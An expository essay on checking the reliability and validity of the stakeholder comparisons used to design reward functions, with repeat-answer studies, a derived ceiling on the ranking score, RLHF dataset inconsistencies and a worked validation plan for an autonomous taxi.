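Training people to give the answers that an algorithm expects might replace their judgement with the researcher's. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that they aim to change only how people use their reward function to compare clips, not the reward function itself. This distinction makes sense because someone can say which van has earned more so far and which is in the better position without changing their mind about what vans should do.

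But the experiments can't establish that only the expression changes, because the researchers gave participants the reward function, so there were no personal views about deliveries to distort. The reply also assumes that a person has a settled preference before being asked. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) dispute this for many answers.

The participants' ratings suggest that the objection applies more strongly to partial return. On a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed), people trained to prefer the higher "score so far" rated their agreement with that rule at 4.2 on average, while those trained in regret rated theirs at 6.3. On the new task, the averages were 4.8 and 6.6. Partial-return training therefore produced consistent answers that people often didn't endorse. These answers can still be useful if everyone treats them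 as reports of what a clip has earned so far, but it would be a mistake to record them as the stakeholder's overall preferences.

People also change their answers without any such training. In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) ran five studies with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. People changed their choices when they were training an AI, to teach it the behaviour they wanted. So a neutral question doesn't guarantee an undistorted answer either.

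One could test the researchers' claim by asking stakeholders with views of their own to compare complete trajectories before and after training. If the trajectories start in the same state and involve no chance, partial return and regret rank them the same way, so training in either model should not change the answers beyond ordinary inconsistency. A larger change would mean that the training had altered more than how people express their preferences.

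## The case for psychometrically validated elicitation

Someone who compares the same two drives a week apart may choose differently the second time. A practitioner who asks only once will never find out. Psychometrics, the study of psychological testing and measurement, has established ways of checking such answers. The argument for using them in reward design has four premises:

1. Practitioners judge a reward function by how well it agrees with stakeholders' answers.
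2. Those answers are measurements of what the stakeholders want.
3. A measurement needs evidence that it is reliable and valid.
4. People who elicit rewards seldom supply that evidence.

If all four are true, practitioners should validate their way of asking before they tune a reward to fit the answers.

### When an answer is a measurement

Some reward errors can be identified without asking stakeholders. In Hungry Thirsty, the task metric determined which rewards were invalid, and a reward function that ranks a crash above a parked car is clearly wrong. But the TAC, from Muslimani and colleagues, scores a reward function only against the stakeholder's answers, so an error in those answers becomes an error in the score.

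An answer can also be a decision. If a taxi company picks one of two driving styles for its fleet, the choice stands because the company is entitled to make it, even if it would have chosen differently on another day. But a practitioner who uses 15 comparisons to rank thousands of other drives is treating the answers as evidence of a lasting preference, and that evidence can be wrong.

*Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) makes the same point about people who label data for AI systems. Labelling involves defining a concept, choosing a way to capture it, applying that method to examples and checking the results. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also describe human judgements in this kind of training as "survey measurements", because the interface and the question affect them.

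### Reliability, validity and invariance

Reliability is the degree to which repeating a measurement gives the same result, and validity is the degree to which the measurement captures what it is meant to capture. A clock that always runs ten minutes fast is reliable but not valid. Agreement between people doesn't establish validity either. Twenty people watching videos of two drives may all prefer the smoother one because its video doesn't show the cyclist the car nearly hit.

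Validity has several parts. Content validity means the questions cover everything relevant, so questions about daytime drives alone can't show how people want a car to drive at night. Convergent validity means different ways of asking give similar results. Predictive validity means the answers predict a later outcome, such as which new drives the person approves of.

The most direct check would compare the answers with a trusted measure of the same thing. According to the glossary of the HRI Scale Database, a resource on questionnaires for human–robot interaction, that field often has no such measure. In reward design, anyone who had one could use it instead of asking people. Researchers therefore often teach participants a scoring rule and check whether the method recovers it, as Knox and colleagues did with the delivery van. This tests the method on a preference they were taught, which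 may be clearer and steadier than their own.

Measurement invariance means that a question measures the same thing in different groups. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of rating a chatbot's reply as "helpful", which one person may take to mean informative and another to mean emotionally supportive. Averaging their ratings mixes two measurements. Repeating the question won't reveal the problem, because each person can apply their own reading consistently.

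People also differ in how they judge trajectories. In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, 21 people judged whether an agent gathering apples among its neighbours' orchards behaved "respectfully". The researchers found 12 features behind the judgements. One person considered only whether the agent stayed in its own quarter of the grid, while three others used seven features each. Only one pair of participants used the same set.

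### Answers without a settled preference

Reliability can fail because there is little to measure. Converse (1964) found that people's answers to several political questions correlated only weakly from one interview to the next. Many seemed to answer without having an opinion, and researchers call such answers non-attitudes. People may give them to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant. Ghafouri and colleagues note that answers shift considerably when a survey adds an "I don't know" option.

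People with real concerns can also give answers that depend on how they are asked. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) documented preference reversals, in which people often choose a gamble with a likely small prize over one with an unlikely large prize, but put a higher price on the second when they value each separately. A taxi passenger might likewise choose the calmer of two drives but give the faster one a higher rating. A practitioner who asked for comparisons would then infer a different reward from one who asked for ratings, and neither practitioner could tell which reward was the passenger's own.

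Slovic (1995) argued that people often construct a preference when asked for one, using whatever considerations come to mind. Wording can change which considerations come to mind. People respond differently to a 90% survival rate and a 10% death rate, although the two are equivalent. This matters for the TAC, which can include gambles. "Arrives safely on 999 trips in 1,000" and "crashes on one trip in 1,000" describe the same option, but a stakeholder might accept the first and reject the second.

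### How often people change their answers

The best evidence on repeated comparisons comes from medical choices. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two imaginary patients should receive the only available kidney. People took part in up to ten sessions over two weeks, and six of the pairs appeared in every session. The researchers varied the order of the patients and their features to make the repeats harder to notice.

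On the pairs that divided participants, about 10% to 18% of a person's answers differed from their own usual choice. On the three uncontroversial pairs in the second study, the figure was 1% or less. That study also asked people to confirm each choice, and they changed fewer than 2% of them, so accidental clicks probably explain little of the difference.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar range from a larger study. It analysed 404 people who had passed every attention check and completed at least three sessions. On average, they changed their answers to repeated pairs about 6% to 20% of the time. This instability was partly a result of how people reasoned, since changes were more common when a pair was difficult for that person, when the person took more of the patients' features into account and when they took longer to decide.

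These results support checking people's answers, but only for some questions. Asking people ten times whether they prefer a safe arrival to a crash would be wasteful. The checks matter most for close trade-offs, where practitioners also most need help.

Evidence about trajectories is much more limited. In *Pref-GUIDE* (2025), 50 people watched agents act and gave feedback as they watched. Stretches of behaviour that looked nearly identical received very different scores at different times. This suggests inconsistency, but a viewer might also have been reacting to what the agent had done just before, or expecting more of it later in training.

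A kidney comparison lists only a few features, so it is more like the imagined trajectories in EARS than like a video clip. Video clips may be easier to judge because they are concrete, or harder because viewers can miss something. So 6% to 20% is a reasonable starting guess for difficult trajectory pairs, but each task needs its own estimate.

### The ceiling on the ranking score

Unreliable answers lower the TAC even for a perfect reward function. Suppose a reward function agrees with a stakeholder's true preferences on a share A of pairs, so that its true TAC without ties is 2A − 1. Now suppose each answer has a chance e of flipping to the opposite. The reward function agrees with the recorded answer if it was right and the answer didn't flip, or if it was wrong and the answer did:

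observed agreement = A(1 − e) + (1 − A)e

Doubling this and subtracting 1 gives

expected TAC = (1 − 2e) × true TAC.

If 15% of answers flip, a perfect reward function has an expected score of 0.70. The practitioner can estimate the flip rate e by repeating some of the comparisons. Two answers to the same pair differ when exactly one of them has flipped, which happens with probability d = 2e(1 − e). The ceiling 1 − 2e therefore equals √(1 − 2d).

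| Chance e that an answer flips | Answers that differ on a repeat | Ceiling on the expected TAC | Expected TAC if the true TAC is 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 0.98 | 0.59 |
| 6% | 11% | 0.88 | 0.53 |
| 10% | 18% | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| 15% | 26% | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| 20% | 32% | 0.60 | 0.36 |

A stakeholder's second set of answers, scored against the first, would do worse than a perfect reward function because both sets contain mistakes. At 15% flips, the second set would score 0.49 on average.

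The formula assumes that the stakeholder has a true preference for every pair, with no ties, and that the chance of a flip does not depend on whether the reward function gets the pair right. It also assumes that nobody fitted the reward function to the same answers, since it could then match the mistakes in them and score above the ceiling. On a small sample, a reward function can also score above the ceiling by chance.

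The kidney studies found that people change their minds more often on hard pairs, which casts doubt on the assumption about flips. Suppose a stakeholder judges 50 easy pairs with 1% flips and 50 hard pairs with 14%. The ceiling on the expected score is then 0.85. A reward function that gets 20 pairs wrong has a true TAC of 0.60, but its expected score is 0.56 if those pairs are all hard and 0.46 if they are all easy. The noise happens to lower the score more for the more obvious mistakes, which is probably what the stakeholder would want.

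Knowing the ceiling helps a practitioner interpret a score. If a reward scores 0.63 and the ceiling is 0.70, most of the remaining disagreement comes from noise in the answers, and further tuning would mostly fit that noise. The ceiling doesn't reveal systematic errors, though, because someone who misreads the question the same way every time has an e of 0.

### Inconsistent ratings in language-model data

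Ghafouri and colleagues looked for unstable answers in two datasets used to study reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains language models on people's judgements. One, PRISM, contains ratings of chatbot replies. The other, from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), contains ratings from 100 people who each scored the harmfulness of the same 150 chatbot prompts from 0 to 100.

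In PRISM, the researchers found 44 cases in which someone had rated an identical reply more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart. One person rated the same chatbot greeting 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classed 25 of the cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as measurement problems such as not reading the reply, and 1 as a real but unsettled preference. They selected these cases because the scores differed, so the 57% classed as non-attitudes does not estimate the rate among ratings in general. The classification also depended on a coder's judgment of whether anyone could hold a stable preference about the content.

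In PluriHarms, three pairs of prompts made the same request in different words. The same person's ratings of the two prompts in a pair differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a rephrased version.

The paper's most prominent result is that removing the most inconsistent raters flipped the majority's harm classification for 18.6% of prompts. Its appendix supports a smaller number. When the researchers drew groups of five raters from only the more consistent half, 17 of the 150 classifications changed, or 11.3%. When they drew from only the less consistent half, 11 changed, or 7.3%. The 18.6% figure appears to be the sum of these two percentages. The paper also reports a 13.2-point shift in mean ratings, but this is the gap between the two halves. Removing one half would move the overall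 mean by about 6.6 points.

"Inconsistent" also has an unusual meaning here. The researchers measured how much a person's ratings varied within a theme, such as self-harm, compared with random sets of prompts rated by the same person. They didn't use repeated answers for this test. But PluriHarms deliberately mixes mild and severe prompts, so someone who carefully separates them within each theme may look inconsistent, while someone who gives every self-harm prompt a 100 looks consistent. This could partly explain why the "consistent" raters gave higher harm ratings. The result shows that the choice of raters affects the labels, but not that the removed ratings were noise.

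Only some of these findings apply to trajectories. Few people are as indifferent between a crash and a safe arrival as they are about a greeting, though they may be closer to that indifference when comparing two equally clumsy failed landings. Asking people to compare trajectories also avoids the problem of their using a 100-point scale differently on different days. The findings about wording apply more directly, especially when the question involves a value such as respect or comfort.

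### What researchers check now

Researchers rarely check whether people give the same answer when asked again. Harvey and colleagues cite a count which found that, of more than 80,000 papers in the main archive of language processing research, 56 reported whether the same person gave the same label twice. When they raised the idea in an interview, one annotator replied, "I don't know that that's ever been done."

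*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* cites a review of preference-based reward learning methods published from 2012 to 2024, which found that fewer than half had been tested on people other than their authors. Muslimani and colleagues tested how robust the TAC is, using 118 preferences about timid and aggressive driving. They recalculated it from random subsets of 25 to 100 preferences and from shorter clips, and it changed little as long as the clips had at least 500 time steps. Both checks reused the same answers, so they couldn't show whether people would give those answers again.

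No instrument for eliciting reward functions from stakeholders appears to have been fully validated psychometrically. The closest work, *Offline Preference-Based Trajectory Evaluation* (Diaz, 2026), checks the validity and reliability of formulas for comparing two agents' performance, for instance by testing whether two halves of a benchmark rank agents in the same order. These formulas use records of each agent's progress rather than stakeholders' answers to questions.

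### Validating the questions for one task

Suppose a company wants a reward function for an autonomous taxi on a fixed route through a town centre. The following validation combines standard psychometric steps with the guidelines Ghafouri and colleagues propose for language-model data. The sample sizes are illustrative.

1. **Define the construct.** The team writes down what it wants to measure, such as how acceptable a complete trip is to the people it affects. It lists what this includes (danger, delay, comfort, legality and effects on people outside the car) and what it leaves out, such as the colour of the taxi.
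2. **Interview stakeholders.** Between 10 and 20 passengers, cyclists and residents watch trips and explain their reactions aloud. The team adds any concerns it missed and notes words that people understand differently.
3. **Pilot the comparisons.** A small group judges pairs of complete trips from the same starting point, with "equally good" and "can't tell" as options. The team replaces clips that hide something important. It also teaches some participants a known scoring rule and checks whether their answers recover it.
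4. **Repeat comparisons after a delay.** In the main study, 60 people each judge 60 pairs, then judge 20 of them again one or two weeks later. The repeats give an estimate of e and the ceiling on the TAC.
5. **Vary the wording and order.** The clips swap sides at random. Half the participants see "Which trip would you rather have taken?" and half see "Which trip was driven better?" For gambles, half see the number of safe arrivals and half the number of crashes. If the answers shift, the team has to decide which question matches its definition.
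6. **Compare the rankings with weights and choices.** Participants say how many minutes of delay they would accept to avoid one episode of hard braking. They also choose between two driving styles for a real trip. If the three methods imply very different trade-offs, the team shows participants the conflict and asks them to resolve it.
7. **Check that groups read the items alike.** The team looks for pairs on which passengers and cyclists differ even when their other answers are similar. Passengers may not notice how close the taxi came to a bicycle. Further interviews can show whether the groups saw different things or wanted different things.
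8. **Predict approval of new behaviour.** The team fits a reward to the answers, trains an agent and shows participants trips that nobody used in the fitting, including some by the new agent. It sets a pass mark beforehand for how well the reward must predict which trips they approve of. It also compares the result with a reward based on a single unvalidated survey.

The last step matters most, because answers can be stable and agree across methods but still miss something that people notice only when they see the finished agent.

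Much of this is impossible with a single expert stakeholder. There are no groups to compare, and 20 repeated pairs provide little information about one person. If someone's true rate of changing answers on a repeat is a quarter, the ceiling estimated from 20 pairs could easily be from 0.3 to 0.9. Repeating all 148 pairs from the Lunar Lander study would narrow that range to about 0.6 to 0.8.

### Disagreement between stakeholders

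When two people answer differently, one may have made a mistake or they may want different things. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) uses "variation" for plausible differences in judgement, and keeps "error" for things like lapses of attention. Harvey and colleagues separate five sources of trouble, which the taxi study could identify as follows:

| Source | Example | How to recognise it | What to do |
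|---|---|---|---|
| Error | A tired passenger picks the wrong clip | The answer changes on a repeat | Add breaks or retrain |
| Ambiguity | "Better" could mean safer or faster | Clearer wording brings answers together | Rewrite the question |
| Impossibility | The camera doesn't show the cyclist | Many people choose "can't tell" | Replace the clip |
| Subjectivity | A passenger wants speed and a resident wants quiet | Each person repeats their own answer | Keep both views |
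| Identity | A language model answers in place of a passenger | Checks on who took part | Remove the answers |

Harvey and colleagues suggest addressing subjectivity with better instructions or a refined set of labels. That suits a team that wants everyone to apply the same definition. But if the aim is to learn what people want, instructions that remove disagreement would also remove information about how their preferences differ.

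Repeated answers show how much of the disagreement is error. Suppose everyone's answers flip 15% of the time. Two people with identical preferences would then disagree on about 26% of pairs, the same as one person answering twice. If two groups disagree on D of the pairs and one person's answers differ on d of them, the share on which the groups' true preferences differ is

s = (D − d) / (1 − 2d).

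With D = 45% and d = 25.5%, s is about 40%. No single reward function can satisfy both groups on those pairs, so the best average true score across two groups of equal size is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. Flips would lower the expected observed score to 0.42. A practitioner who saw only the 0.42 might blame the reward function, even though the groups disagree and someone has to decide whose preferences to follow. The formula counts any difference in how the groups read the question as a difference in preference, so the invariance check has to come first.

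Explanations can help separate errors from legitimate disagreement in individual answers. In *VariErr NLI* (2024), four annotators labelled 500 items about whether one sentence follows from another, and gave reasons for their labels. They later judged their own reasons and each other's. A label is probably an error if the annotator who gave it later rejects their own reason for it. Otherwise, it may be a legitimate alternative. Taxi passengers could likewise give one-sentence reasons for their choices, then judge their own and each other's reasons later.

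The apple-gathering study shows why both kinds of evidence are useful. Its participants agreed only modestly about respect, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.336, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. That could be because they had different values or because they answered carelessly. But models trained on one person's labels averaged 59% balanced accuracy, while a model trained on everyone's labels reached 48%, about the 50% expected from guessing. Carelessness would not make people's answers easier to predict from their own other answers, so some of the disagreement probably reflected different values.

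### Objections to validation

If people construct preferences as they answer, there may be no true preference for the answers to measure, in which case the ceiling formula does not apply. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) point out in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* that RLHF assumes preferences exist and can be quantified. Some behavioural economists reject the assumption that preferences exist and regard them as a convenient summary of habits, norms and duties.

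This objection is right about some comparisons, and repeating questions can help show which ones. People in the kidney study almost always repeated their answers to uncontroversial pairs, so those answers reflected something stable. If someone chooses the calmer drive 75% of the time across different wordings and days, Ghafouri and colleagues would accept that as a weak preference, and a reward can reflect it. If the choice changes with the wording, the practitioner should not claim to have found a preference. The company could then make the trade-off openly and take responsibility for it, or choose a policy that does reasonably well under either answer.

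Another response is to help people form a preference before measuring it, as the dialogue in the apple-gathering study did. Participants' later answers may have been better thought out, but the language model had also influenced them by suggesting features to consider. Keswani and colleagues raise a related problem. When someone's answers become simpler over several sessions, the person may have settled on what matters or may just be tired. The practitioner can't tell which from choices alone, and has to ask for reasons as well.

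Validation is also expensive. If each comparison takes two minutes, the 20 repeats in the taxi study would take 60 people a total of 40 hours. The results might not apply to another town or to a delivery robot. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that teams can start small. They estimate that repeating a few items adds 5% to 10% to the cost of collecting answers, while a full validation adds at least 50%. A team could reuse its question wording and procedures elsewhere, but would need new evidence that they work there. A few repeats are probably enough for a game character, but for a fleet of taxis, a full validation could cost less than retraining after residents object to how the taxis drive.

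That benefit is still a prediction, and Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has established whether filtering or weighting answers by these checks leads to better reward models. The argument for checking reliability is stronger, because the ceiling follows from simple arithmetic and a practitioner can't interpret a TAC of 0.6 without knowing the ceiling. The case for the full procedure depends on studies like the final step of the taxi example, which compares a reward built from validated answers with one built from ordinary answers.

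Filtering out inconsistent people could also silence some stakeholders. Ghafouri and colleagues found that age, education, politics and other traits predicted little of the inconsistency in their data, which suggests that filtering wouldn't remove a whole demographic group. But the PluriHarms analysis included only 97 people, so it could have missed smaller effects. Filtering would still have removed a point of view, because the raters classed as inconsistent were more permissive than the rest.

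Such differences of opinion can have recognisable causes. Li and colleagues found that people with more experience of online toxicity rated prompts as more harmful, while more educated people rated them as less harmful. In the kidney data, the people who changed their answers most tended to weigh more of the patients' features. A strict consistency filter would favour people who decide by a single rule over those who find the choice difficult because they weigh more features.

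Practitioners can avoid most of this harm by using the checks to fix questions before excluding anyone. Harvey and colleagues describe annotation managers who treated widespread disagreement as error and refused to pay the workers, when the task was probably unclear. If a team does exclude answers, it should set the exclusion rule in advance, publish the TAC with and without the excluded answers, and report who was removed and what they preferred.
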